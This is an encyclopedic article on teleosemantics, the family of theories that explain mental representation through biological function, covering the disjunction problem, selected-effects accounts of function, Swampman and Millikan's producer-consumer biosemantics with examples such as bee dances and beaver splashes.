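# Teleosemantics: biological function as the source of representational content

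## Mental content and the problem of error

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that use biological function to explain how one thing can represent another. Beliefs, perceptions, maps and animal calls are all about something beyond themselves, but it is not obvious how a physical state, such as a pattern of brain activity, could be about anything. Most teleosemanticists accept that the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection kept hearts for that effect. Teleosemanticists hold that what a mental state represents likewise depends on what selection or learning favoured in the systems that produce and use it. The philosophers Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske published early versions in the mid-1980s. Much of the appeal of these theories was that they might explain how a state can be about something and still be wrong, which simpler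 causal theories could not do.

### Content, vehicles and truth

Papineau's chapter *The Teleological Theory of Representation* uses the example of a person who has never seen Lima but believes that it is the capital of Peru. The puzzle is how an arrangement of neurons inside a skull can be about that city. The neurons are the belief's vehicle, the physical state that carries its content. The content is what the belief represents as being the case, here that Lima is the capital of Peru. Different vehicles can carry the same content, and ink on a page can also represent that Lima is the capital.

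A representation's content determines its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it is true or accurate. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, pictures them as a line dividing the possibilities that would make the representation true from the rest. Maps and pictures also have truth conditions, though dense ones that are hard to put into words. If Peru moved its capital to Cusco, the belief that Lima is its capital would keep its content but become false. It would then be a misrepresentation, a representation that occurs when the condition it represents does not hold.

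A mental state that could not be false on a cloudy day would not be the belief that today is sunny. Millikan (1995), in *Pushme pullyu Representations*, credits the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano with a version of this idea and concludes that an explanation of misrepresentation belongs at the core of any theory of representation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two questions that a theory of mental content has to answer. The representational status question asks what makes a state a representation at all, when most physical states, such as bruises and puddles, have no content. The content-determination question asks why a representation has the content it does, for example why a belief is about Lima rather than Quito. Answering one does not necessarily answer the other. Most of the debate has been about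 content determination, which is where the problem of error arises.

Interpretation cannot fully explain why vehicles have content. Sentences may have content because English speakers associate the words with certain thoughts, but those thoughts have content too, and if they get it from interpretation by further thoughts, the explanation never ends. Papineau concludes that some states must have content in their own right, which philosophers call original intentionality ("intentionality" is the traditional word for aboutness). Many philosophers trace it to consciousness, since the experience of seeing a tree seems to include there being a tree before you. Papineau rejects this because he thinks states with the same conscious character could have represented something else or nothing. This claim is contested, but anyone who accepts it has to look for the source of content elsewhere.

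### What the explanation may use

Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) gives the usual formulation of what a theory must provide at a minimum, which is a claim of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C contains no intentional or semantic vocabulary. C therefore cannot use "means", "refers", "true", "believes" or "intends", but it can appeal to causes, correlations, laws of nature and historical facts. Such a theory is naturalistic in the sense that it explains representation in terms of things that do not themselves represent anything.

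Philosophers disagree about whether they need such a theory. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, doubts that anyone has shown why a property must depend on physical properties in order to be real. But he grants that someone who believes in the dependence owes an account of it, because otherwise it is a mystery how a configuration of molecules could necessitate a belief about composers. Keeping to the permitted vocabulary does not by itself make a theory explanatory. Robert Cummins illustrates this in the chapter *Covariance II* with caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be. One could define caloric as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. That definition picks something out without circularity, but it does not explain what caloric is.

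Fodor knew of only two naturalistic candidates for C, resemblance and causation, and he thought resemblance hopeless. A sitter resembles their portrait just as it resembles them, but the sitter does not represent the portrait. And if resemblance were enough for representation, a thought about one particular tiger would also be about every other tiger that looked just like it. Causation does better on both counts because it runs in one direction and holds between particulars, as when one tiger, and not its double, leaves a set of prints.

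### The crude causal theory

The simplest causal proposal, which Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that a state of type R means F if and only if Fs always cause Rs. As his 1987 wording makes clear, "always" here means that *all* Fs cause Rs and *only* Fs do.

The demand that only Fs cause Rs is what rules out error. Suppose that Joan has a type of brain state, R, which cats usually cause in her, and which we would like to call her belief that a cat is present. One evening a small fox crosses the garden and Joan goes into state R. The natural description is that she falsely believes there is a cat. The crude causal theory does not permit it:

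1. R means cat only if nothing except cats causes Rs.
2. A small fox has just caused an R, so R does not mean cat.
3. What does hold on every occasion when Joan is in R, this one included, is that a cat or a small fox is present. So that is what R means.
4. A small fox is present. Joan's belief is therefore true.

The same reasoning applies to anything else that might fool her, such as a raccoon or a cushion seen in poor light. Each apparent error would count as a correct application of a broader content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the theory assigns "either-or" contents to states that plainly do not have them. Fodor argued in general terms that if situations of kind S and of kind T both cause Rs, then R correlates better with the disjunction (S or T) than with either alone, so a theory that determines content by the best correlation implies that R represents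 the disjunction.

Cummins has two replies to the objection that foxes do not cause R *reliably* and that only reliable causes should count. First, if the circumstances are described in enough detail (this fox, this distance, this light), the fox does reliably produce R in them. Second, some mistakes are systematic. Shrews reliably cause false mouse-beliefs in a person who takes every shrew for a mouse.

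The requirement that all Fs cause Rs raises its own problem, since most cats never come near Joan and cause nothing in her. Cummins observes that dropping the requirement does not help, because if R can mean cat when only some cats cause it, nothing prevents it from meaning only those cats, or only the black-and-white ones. Keeping the requirement means that Joan must respond to every cat, or at least to every cat that gets a fair chance, and it is hard to define "a fair chance" without mentioning what Joan knows and infers.

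Unwanted disjuncts can also arise without any mistake. Boghossian points out that thoughts cause other thoughts. Thinking that platypuses are not mammals may lead someone to think that cows are, and the second thought is true even though no cow caused it. The disjunction problem is therefore somewhat wider than the problem of error. A theory of content has to pick out, from everything that can cause a state, the one condition that the state represents.

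### Why "supposed to" looked like the missing ingredient

Dretske had tried to solve this problem in 1981 by appeal to learning. While a pupil is acquiring a concept, a teacher makes sure that only the right things trigger the new state, and those things fix its content. After training, other things may trigger the state, and then it is false. Fodor objected that there is no sharp line between learning a symbol and using it, and that the proposal gives innate representations no way to be false. His main objection was that if a fox can trigger the pupil's cat-state after training, a fox would presumably have triggered it during training too, had one wandered in. Training therefore linked the state to cats or foxes, so its content is again disjunctive. Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the response to the fox, but then the teacher's intentions fix the content, and intentions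 are among the things the theory has to explain.

Another proposal was that a state represents only what causes it in favourable circumstances. Fodor tested this proposal with a thermometer and a coin. The column in a thermometer varies with air temperature so long as there is a vacuum in the tube, and if the vacuum is spoiled, the reading is wrong. The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with air temperature so long as body temperature stays fixed, and with body temperature so long as air temperature stays fixed. Nobody can say which of the two the coin registers and which is a background condition. The thermometer doesn't raise this problem because its function is to measure air temperature.

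He reached the same result with tree rings. If a burrowing insect leaves marks just like an extra ring, correlations do not settle whether the marks misrepresent the tree's age, accurately represent the insect's work, or represent nothing. But if some mechanism produced rings to serve as a calendar, a ring made when the mechanism malfunctioned would still represent a year, though wrongly, because faulty and sound rings would have the same function. Fodor remarked that in cases like this, everything depends on "supposed to".

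For Joan, this would supply what the crude theory lacked. If R is supposed to occur when there is a cat, then an R caused by a fox still represents a cat, but falsely.

But thermometers get their purposes from people's intentions, so the naturalist can no more appeal to those purposes than to the teacher's intentions. The naturalist needs purposes that nobody intended, and biology appears to supply them. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Nobody intended it to have that function, and saying that it does describes the gland without implying that anyone *ought* to do anything. The difference between what an organ is supposed to do and what it does gives the naturalist a model for the difference between what a state represents and what is actually the case.

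Fodor soon preferred a solution that does not appeal to purposes. In his later theory, shrews cause mouse-thoughts only because mice do. If mice stopped causing these thoughts, shrews would stop too, but mice could still cause them if shrews did not. The thoughts therefore mean mouse, and shrews cause them in error. Cummins replies that this asymmetry holds only if we imagine the two links breaking in different ways. To break the link from mice, we must suppose that a mousey appearance no longer prompts the thought, which also breaks the link from shrews. But to break the link from shrews alone, we must suppose that shrews stop looking like mice. If we apply the same rule to both cases, the asymmetry disappears. Cummins admits that he has no conclusive argument against using two rules, only a strong suspicion that nothing so contrived explains why a thought is about mice.

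### The first teleosemantic theories

The most elaborate early account is in Millikan's *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984). In *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), Millikan summarised the book as defining a thing's function by its history rather than its present powers, and then building an account of intentionality on that definition. On this definition, a diseased heart can have a function it cannot perform. Papineau's *Representation and explanation* (1984) starts from a criticism of functionalism, the view that mental states are whatever plays a certain causal role between perception and behaviour. Papineau argued that causal roles give the structure of the cognitive mechanism, but that to find out what its states represent we must also ask what its parts are for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents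 what it has the function of indicating. A state cannot indicate a condition that does not obtain, but it can have the function of indicating that condition and fail to do so.

Teleosemanticists agree that function fixes content, but disagree about which function does so and how. Their stock example is a frog. When something small, dark and moving crosses the frog's field of view, its visual system produces an internal signal and its tongue darts out. Usually the frog catches a meal, but sometimes it catches an inedible pellet. Philosophers have variously taken the signal to mean that there is a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving.

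### Content and tracking

A state *tracks* a condition when it varies reliably with that condition. A working thermometer tracks the temperature, and Joan's state R tracks cats to the extent that it occurs when cats are nearby and not otherwise. The crude causal theory in effect made content a matter of perfect tracking, so it could not account for mistakes. If function fixes content instead, a state may represent one thing while tracking another, or tracking nothing very well. It is much less clear how far what a state represents can differ from what it tracks.

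Papineau's discussion of vervet monkeys suggests that what a signal means can be very different from what usually causes it. Vervets have an alarm call for eagles, which makes other vervets look up. Papineau supposes, without claiming that this is true of real vervets, that clouds and aeroplanes prompt most of these calls. A needless glance upward does little harm and missing an eagle may be fatal, so selection could favour monkeys that call at the slightest hint of an eagle. On Papineau's view, the call would still mean eagle, and most calls would be false.

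Angela Mendelovici (2012) raises the opposite objection in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*. She considers the possibility that nothing in the world is coloured, so that colour experience is wrong in the same way every time. She argues that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, which she groups together as "tracking theories", have difficulty allowing for this. If a certain kind of surface regularly produces experiences of red, and creatures have benefited from this regularity, such a theory may imply that the experience represents that surface and so is not in error. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, reports that Marc Artiga, replying for teleosemantics, accepts that it excludes clean cases of reliable misrepresentation but denies that this counts against it.

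Teleosemantics seems to allow a signal to be false most of the time, but not an experience to be false all of the time. Whether content fixed by function implies that representations track real conditions depends first on what a function is and on how much something must do for selection to preserve it.

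## How selection gives a part its function

Hearts regularly pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping is their function. Etiological accounts explain the difference by history ("etiology" is the study of causes). On these accounts, a part's function is what earlier parts of its type did that led natural selection to favour the type. The best-known version is the selected effects theory. In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon reject this theory but describe it as the most widely accepted etiological account.

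### Neander's definition

The philosopher Karen Neander gave an influential definition of function in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). On her account, a part's function is to do whatever parts of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces the part. Inclusive fitness is an organism's own reproductive success together with the help it gives to its relatives' reproduction.

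Ancestral hearts pumped blood and made a thumping noise. Pumping carried oxygen round the body, so animals whose hearts pumped better left more offspring, and the genes for building such hearts spread. Selection therefore favoured hearts that were noisy, but the noise did not help them spread. A silent heart that pumped equally well would have spread just as fast. The noise is now useful to doctors with stethoscopes, but that usefulness does not explain why people have hearts.

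The definition also makes sense of how biologists explain why a part exists. For example, "to protect their young" seems a good answer when someone asks why koalas have pouches. *The Strangeness of Functions* calls this feature of functions "explanatory depth" and raises the puzzle of how an effect could explain its cause. On the etiological account, koalas have pouches because earlier pouches protected young, not because today's pouches do.

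### Malfunction

On this account, a part belongs to a type by descent, and its function depends on what earlier members of that type did. In Millikan's version, the types are families of items copied from one another, which biologists would call homologues. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because its present condition changes neither its descent nor what its predecessors did.

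If a part's functions were some of its present causal powers, pumping would not be a function of a heart that cannot pump, so the heart could not be failing to perform that function. Millikan made this a main objection to nonhistorical analyses of function.

The published definitions are vaguer about how much selection must have contributed to a trait's spread. In a small population, a trait may spread mostly by luck, with some useful effect making its extinction only slightly less likely. John Matthewson has suggested that functions come in degrees. Justine Kingsbury replies that any degree of selection is enough. If Kingsbury is right, a system for producing signals need not have been very accurate to acquire a function, so long as it was a little more useful than the variants it competed with.

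### Vestigial parts and recent selection

An emu's wings descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight. If all past selection counted, the definition would make flying the function of those wings, and every emu's wings would be defective. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed "modern history" versions in the early 1990s, on which only recent selection counts. Hearts keep their function because selection still weeds out mutations that make them pump badly. Selection stopped acting against poor flight in emus long ago, so their wings have lost that function.

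This kind of maintenance requires variation. If no harmful mutations arose for a while, there would be no selection and, strictly, the part would have no function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Schwartz supplements the account by letting a part keep its function through such a period as long as it is still useful.

### Functions without selection

Robert Cummins's systemic account, published in 1975, defines a part's function as its contribution to what a complex system does, whatever the part's history. Biologists identify these contributions when they explain a system's activity by breaking it down into what each part does. Defenders of the etiological account agree that biologists do this, but object that a heart that has stopped contributes nothing, so the systemic account cannot classify it as malfunctioning. Some of Cummins's allies answer that biologists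 do not need the concept of malfunction, and others that a part is abnormal when it behaves in a statistically unusual way. But on the second view, a disease that blinded nearly every member of a species would make blindness normal for its eyes. In *Functional analysis and the species design*, Neander (2017) argues that physiologists themselves rely on a notion of normal function that Cummins's original definition does not capture.

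On Bence Nanay's modal account, a trait has the function of doing X, roughly, if doing X would contribute to the organism's fitness. A failing heart still has the function of pumping because pumping would help the animal, so Nanay can allow for malfunction without appealing to the past. But this condition seems too easy to meet. Filtering poisons from the blood would also help the animal a great deal, yet nobody thinks that ordinary hearts are failing to filter. Nanay could count only possibilities close to the actual situation, but he would then need a measure of closeness that does not already assume what hearts are for.

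Gualtiero Piccinini's goal-contribution account avoids this by requiring regularity. A function is a regular contribution to an organism's biological goals, which include survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Hearts do not regularly filter poisons, so filtering is not their function. But a contribution has to be regular across some population. If that population is the animals alive now, the blinding disease is a problem again, because seeing is no longer a regular contribution once nearly all the eyes have failed. Piccinini and Corey Maley allow the population to extend into the past. This restores the function of the eyes, but it makes functions partly historical after all.

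### Do selected functions explain why parts exist?

Defenders of the etiological account often say that, unlike other theories of function, it picks out effects that explain why parts exist. Christie, Brusse and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* that this holds only when evolution is unusually simple.

Their simple case is a zebra population in which stripes deter biting flies and the flies' preferences never change. A striped mutant suffers fewer bites and has more foals, and stripes spread until every zebra has them. Here the function explains why zebras have stripes. Now suppose the flies evolve too and specialise on whichever pattern is most common among the animals they bite. Stripes then deter flies only while stripes are rare, and would attract more bites if they became common. The definition still gives stripes the function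 of deterring flies, but it leaves out their rarity, which explains why they deterred flies.

The Gouldian finch of northern Australia is a real example. Red-headed birds are aggressive and drive black-headed birds from nesting cavities, while black-headed birds put more effort into raising their young. Wild populations contain about three black-headed birds to each red-headed one. Biologists model this with the Hawk-Dove game. Let V be the value of a nest and C the cost of losing a fight, with C greater than V. A Hawk takes the whole of V from a Dove, two Doves get V/2 each, and two Hawks fight and average (V − C)/2 each. If a proportion p of the population are Hawks, the average payoffs are:

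- Hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V
- Dove: (1 − p)V/2

These are equal when p = V/C. Below that proportion Hawks do better and increase, and above it Doves do, so the population settles at V/C.

The selected function of the red-heads' high testosterone is to defeat rivals for nests. As Christie and colleagues point out, this function does not explain why a quarter of the finches have high testosterone, or why black-heads persist. It may not even explain why there are any red-heads, since models of the species suggest that their numbers would collapse without black-heads to keep the population productive.

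Changing environments cause similar trouble. If a plant lineage multiplies by 1 in good years and by 0.5 in bad ones, its average over one year of each is 0.75. But growth compounds, so the lineage shrinks by half over those two years, which is equivalent to multiplying by about 0.707 each year. A lineage that multiplies by 0.71 every year has a lower average but does better in the long run. Some annual plants hedge similarly by producing seeds that germinate in different years, so that a drought cannot kill them all. To explain this trait, a biologist has to mention both the droughts and the good years, but a selected function covers only the occasions on which the trait helped.

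Christie and colleagues think the problem is worst for signals, which is where teleosemanticists most need functions. Sending an honest signal helps only if others respond well to it, and responding helps only if the signals are fairly reliable, so the value of each behaviour depends on how common the other is. Cases fit the etiological account neatly only when one side cannot adapt, as when an orchid mimics a female wasp and exploits the males.

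### Whether content needs the full explanation

Several replies concede that a trait's function is only part of the explanation for it. Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, observes that even in the simplest cases, a full explanation would also mention the trait's genetic basis and the available alternatives. Okasha argues that the theory's main attraction is that it gives claims about function an objective basis. This requires only that we can work out a trait's function from its history, and we need not be able to do the reverse. But Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, asks what justifies singling out the selected effects if many factors helped to produce a trait.

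Shea (2024) argues in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?* that correct representation explains why behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. A theory of content therefore needs to specify which outcomes counted as successes and what conditions made them possible. There is good reason to leave out the rest of the trait's evolutionary history, including the occasions when it did harm.

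Shea applies this to the finches by supposing that one internal state responds to other finches and a second to nest sites, and that in red-heads the two together trigger an attack. Attacking helped the ancestors of today's red-heads only when the nest was good and the bird guarding it would give way. So the first state represents that a *passive* finch is present. If that is right, the state is false whenever a red-head attacks another red-head, even though it responds to finches of both kinds.

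In the plant case, a seed that germinates in its first spring has the function of doing so, and it succeeds if it rains that year. The parent's trait of producing mixed seeds has the separate function of producing the mixture. That trait succeeded because both droughts and good years occurred over the generations.

Functions are harder to assign in populations that never reach a stable equilibrium. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males outcompete blue ones, blue outcompete yellow, and yellow outcompete orange, so each type rises and falls in turn. Okasha thinks it is wrong to assign functions here, because at any time most males are using a strategy that selection is working against. Requiring a trait to be useful now would not help much, since its function would then come and go with the cycle. Shea is more hopeful, suggesting that an effect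 may count as a strategy's function if it consistently keeps the strategy from dying out. Okasha does not think the difficulty affects teleosemantics, because signals in populations without a stable equilibrium mostly seem to lack content anyway.

Shea's reply defends the use of selected functions in theories of content, but it changes the reason for using them. They matter because they identify successes, and it is not obvious that success has to depend on history.

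### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, from 1987, illustrates this point. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson was addressing his own theory, on which thought depends on a person's past interactions with the world, but the case is at least as serious a problem for teleosemantics.

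Swampman's heart is not a copy of earlier hearts, and selection did not shape it, so on the etiological account it has no function. The same goes for his brain, so standard teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions. He shares Davidson's brain chemistry and any content that depends only on what is inside the skin, but he lacks states that are true or false, at least until he has had time to learn something, if learning can also confer functions. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of naturalistic colleagues, which found that the Swampman case was the main thing keeping them from accepting teleosemantics.

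One reply is that the intuition is mistaken. Neander argued that in nature, intricate organisation always results from some process of design or selection, so we infer functions from appearances, which works well except in imaginary cases like this one. Neander and Millikan also compare content to water. In 1700 it would have been natural to think that water could exist without H2O, but it could not, because water is H2O. Similarly, they argue, Swampman may be possible, but he could not have beliefs.

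In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) tries to show that this is more than a dispute about words. Millikan calls a group a "real kind" if its members are alike for a reason, so that we can learn about some by studying others. Humans are alike because they inherit copies of genes from the same pool, under steady selection. Davidson and Swampman are alike because their molecules have the same arrangement. Davidson belongs to both kinds, but it does not follow that other people and Swampman share one. Humans salivate, so Davidson probably did, and we can infer that Swampman does too because he is a replica of Davidson. But this inference depends on Davidson, and nothing else connects Swampman with humans in general. Millikan concludes that human psychology, as an empirical science, does not cover Swampman.

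Many philosophers remain unpersuaded because they think experience depends only on the body's present physical state, in which case Swampman is conscious if Davidson was. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a representation. Dretske held instead that experience also depends on history. Neander and Papineau accept that Swampman might be conscious but deny that he would therefore represent anything.

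Papineau came to doubt this line when a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. Consciousness alone does not seem to explain why this would be wrong, because most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. Swamppeople seem to matter because they make plans and form relationships, which they could not do without representations. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, Papineau (2001) therefore replies instead that merely possible cases are irrelevant. We ordinarily identify beliefs by their role in guiding action, and teleosemantics is a claim about which states fill that role in the actual world. A thirsty traveller in an imaginary desert would gladly drink a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition, and this is no evidence that chemistry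 is wrong about water. Similarly, we might care about Swamppeople, and even credit them with beliefs, while holding that actual beliefs are states with a history of selection.

Papineau admits that the existence of many *actual* Swamppeople would refute the theory. *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* (Peters 2014) offers an argument similar to Davidson's that does not rely on a fictitious creature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Schulte objects that the reply gives up the reduction of content to function, because if Swampman could have beliefs without a history, then having a history is not what it is to have beliefs. Anyone who wants the reduction therefore has reason to move back towards Millikan's position. The comparison with water is also weaker than it first appears. Papineau notes that water's chemical composition helps to cause its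 behaviour, whereas a history of selection adds nothing to what a brain state can now do. He thinks that knowing the history is still useful, just as knowing that a spinning wheel was once a bicycle would help to explain its quirks.

The remaining option is to define function without appeal to history. On Nanay's account, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping because pumping would keep him alive, and his brain states can have content on similar grounds. Nanay holds that a state that directly guides action represents a condition if carrying information about that condition (roughly, making the condition more or less probable) would contribute to the organism's fitness. Piccinini's account is less obviously helpful, since Swampman has no population of his own in which his parts could make a regular contribution. The worry that Nanay's test is too easy to pass also applies to content.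 An animal's brain state could usefully carry information about a great many things, and it does not represent them all.

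## Content fixed by the system that uses a signal

When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Ruth Millikan's theory of content, known as biosemantics, explains the splash's meaning in terms of the beavers that respond to it. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and wasted energy when there was none, so the splash represents danger. Millikan uses selected functions to identify past successes, and derives a signal's content from the conditions those successes depended on.

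### Producers, consumers and the mapping rule

On Millikan's theory, every representation is a message that a producer makes and one or more consumers act on. Natural selection or learning must have shaped the producer and consumers to cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan means the theory to cover maps, sentences and animal calls as well as brain states. For the beaver's splash, the producer and consumers are whole animals. Inside a frog, the visual system produces the signal and the mechanism that controls the tongue consumes it.

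Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, explain why a consumer's success bears on a signal's content. A consumer has some effect to bring about, such as getting a beaver out of a predator's reach. Its success depends partly on a state of the world that it cannot respond to directly. The diving beavers have not seen the predator, but they can respond to the splash. If responding to the signal brings more success than always behaving the same way, teleosemanticists explain the improvement by a relation between the signal and the state of the world. They take this relation to be the basic form of representation.

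To find out what a signal represents, one can follow four steps:

1. Identify the producer and the consumer.
2. Find the consumer's selected function.
3. Look at the past occasions on which consumers of this type performed that function and selection kept them as a result.
4. Find the correspondence between signals and conditions that helps to explain how they succeeded on those occasions.

This correspondence is the mapping rule. It pairs each signal that the producer can send with a condition, which is the signal's content.

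Millikan calls the explanation in the last step a Normal explanation, with a capital N to mark the technical sense. The conditions it has to mention are Normal conditions, and they need not be common. Meeting an ovum is a Normal condition for a sperm cell, though very few sperm ever meet one. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, gives a compact definition of content in these terms. A signal R represents a condition S if and only if:

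- R passes from a producer to a consumer, and the producer has the function of helping the consumer by making R when S obtains.
- The least detailed Normal explanation of how the consumer performed its own function has to mention S.

Artiga applies the definition to the red-backed salamander, which forages less when it detects certain odours in the water. These odours often come from garter snakes, which eat salamanders. Some internal state links the salamander's detection of the odour to its change in behaviour. Staying still helped ancestral salamanders because a predator was nearby. The odour itself is harmless, and without a predator the salamander only lost a chance to feed or mate. So the state represents a predator, although the odour triggers it. Philosophers call this content distal (far along the causal chain from the receptors) rather than proximal.

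### The beaver's splash

Millikan counts the time and place of the beaver's splash as parts of the signal, so two splashes that sound exactly alike are different signals if one occurs at dawn by the dam and the other at dusk by the lodge.

The consumers are the beavers that hear the splash, and the relevant function of their response is to get them away from danger. On the occasions that mattered for selection, they dived and escaped something that threatened them there and then. Danger on the far side of the forest or the following week would not explain why diving helped. The mapping rule is therefore:

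*splash at place l and time t* → *danger at place l and time t*

A splash that a beaver makes when nothing threatens still falls under this rule and falsely represents danger at that place and time. The rule comes from the occasions on which diving helped, so false alarms do not add "or a harmless noise" to the content, as they would on the crude causal theory. Splashes had to coincide with danger only often enough for beavers to benefit from diving when they heard one.

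### The honeybee's dance

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances for other bees. In part of the dance, the waggle run, it moves forward while waggling its body. The angle between this run and the vertical matches the angle between the directions of the nectar and the sun. The length of the run indicates how far away the nectar is. The bees that follow the dance then fly off to look for the nectar.

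The dancer is the producer, and the bees that follow it are the consumers. Their response has the function of bringing them to nectar. On past occasions when it did so, a bee that had followed a dance at angle θ flew at angle θ from the sun, and there was nectar in that direction. The same holds for distance, so the rule is:

*dance at angle θ with a run of length w, at hive l and time t* → *nectar at angle θ from the sun and at the distance that goes with w, measured from l, at t*

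Bees occasionally find nectar without a true dance. A bee might follow a dance that points to an empty field and come across a flowering hedge on the way. Its response would then have performed its function, although the dance was false. Millikan therefore defines a signal's content by what its consumer needs to perform its function *in the Normal way*. This qualification excludes lucky finds, which do not explain why selection kept the bees' habit of following dances.

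### Signals that nobody has sent before

On Millikan's account, a bee dance can have content even if no bee has ever profited from that particular dance. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, explains that the mechanism that produces dances has a relational function, which is to send other bees in whatever direction corresponds to the dance. Each dance derives its own function from this one. If by chance no bee had ever danced at exactly 84 degrees to the vertical, the function of the first such dance would still be to send bees 84 degrees from the sun. The same applies to a new combination of a familiar angle and a familiar distance.

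Millikan illustrates derived functions with the chameleon. A mechanism in its skin rearranges pigment to match the background and so hides the animal from predators. If a chameleon sits on a surface whose colour none of its ancestors met, the resulting pattern is new, but its function is still to hide the chameleon. By the same reasoning, a thought that nobody has had before can have a function, and so a content, because the mechanisms that produced it have functions.

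Millikan calls the mapping rule an isomorphism because it preserves relations among the signals. Let I be the rule that takes each dance to a direction, f the operation of rotating a dance by 10 degrees, and g the operation of rotating a direction by 10 degrees. Then for any dance x:

I(f(x)) = g(I(x))

Take a dance at 74 degrees. One can rotate it to 84 degrees and then apply the rule, which gives 84 degrees from the sun. Or one can apply the rule first, which gives 74 degrees from the sun, and then rotate that direction by 10 degrees. The answer is the same. With the splash, the operation is a change of time or place, and with sentences it can be the replacement of one name by another. (If two different signals have the same content, the rule is strictly a homomorphism, which allows several signals to share a condition.)

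### Does the isomorphism do any work?

Millikan has sometimes written as if isomorphism were the basic relation of representing and function only explained how representations can be false. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that isomorphisms are too easy to find. Any two sets with the same number of members can be paired off in many ways, and each pairing preserves some relation, however contrived. Shea accepts the mathematical point but thinks the objection does not apply to Millikan's theory, because the isomorphism follows from the theory and does not help to fix content.

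Shea's argument uses an imaginary bee species that indicates distance by the number of waggles. The table shows two codes these bees might use.

| Waggles | Orderly code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

The orderly code, which divides 300 metres by the number of waggles, and the scrambled code, which is just a list, both pair every signal with a distance. Which code the bees use depends on how consumers respond to the signals and on the history of their successes. If the bees that watched three waggles flew 100 metres and thrived because there was nectar there, three waggles meant 100 metres. If they flew 60 metres and thrived because the nectar was there, three waggles meant 60 metres.

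The difference matters for new signals. Six waggles would mean 50 metres in the orderly code if a single mechanism that follows the formula produced the bees' behaviour. The scrambled code assigns no meaning to six waggles. So content extends to new signals because the producer and consumer work systematically, and an isomorphism alone would not be enough.

Some representations depend on a resemblance that their users exploit. Shea's example is planning a walk with a map of Oxford. The shortest route in centimetres on the paper is also the shortest in metres on the ground, so a person can compare routes on the map without walking them. Bees don't use dances this way, since a bee responds to the dance in front of it, and a scrambled code would serve it just as well if dancers used the code equally reliably.

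Pain and Mann combine the two kinds of content in an account of predictive processing, the theory that the brain contains a hierarchy of models, each of which predicts the input of the model below it. When a prediction is wrong, an error signal travels back up. Pain and Mann accept an existing proposal that the models represent the world by structural resemblance. In a rat that has learned to press a lever for food, for example, the probabilities linking lever, sensations and food in the model resemble the causal links between those things in the world. The signals between models get their content from selected functions instead. A higher model uses an error signal to correct itself, and the corrections improve its later predictions when the signal matches the size of the error. The signal therefore represents how wrong the prediction was.

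Predictions go down the hierarchy, so here the higher model is the producer. It is further from the senses than the lower model, so it is hard to see how it could supply information that the lower one lacks. Pain and Mann compare it to a housebound analyst who receives letters from many forgetful servants. By combining and keeping what they report, the analyst can come to know more about the outside world than any of them does.

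Pain and Mann claim only that the signals would have these contents if the brain contains such hierarchies, not that it is known to contain them. Their account of the models also faces a problem Fodor raised for resemblance, since a model might resemble two parts of the world equally well. The model's function could determine which of them it represents, but then resemblance alone would not fix its content.

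### Telling a consumer what to do

The contents discussed so far concern how things are. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, distinguishes descriptive representations from directive ones, using an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A grocery list can be an inventory of what someone has bought, which is descriptive, or a list of what to buy, which is directive. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the list when it is an inventory, but in what the shopper bought when it is a shopping list.

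The content of a descriptive representation is the condition that must hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the Normal way. A directive representation has the function of getting the consumer to bring about a certain result, and that result is its content. Desires are directive on this view. Most of them may go unfulfilled, but people have the capacity for desire because desires sometimes led their ancestors to bring about what they wanted.

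Millikan thinks that the simplest representations are both descriptive and directive, and calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal. When a hen finds food, it calls its chicks. The call's function is to bring them over to eat, so its directive content is that they come and eat. Coming over gets them fed only if food is there, so the call's descriptive content is that there is food. A bee's dance likewise represents where the nectar is and directs other bees to go there.

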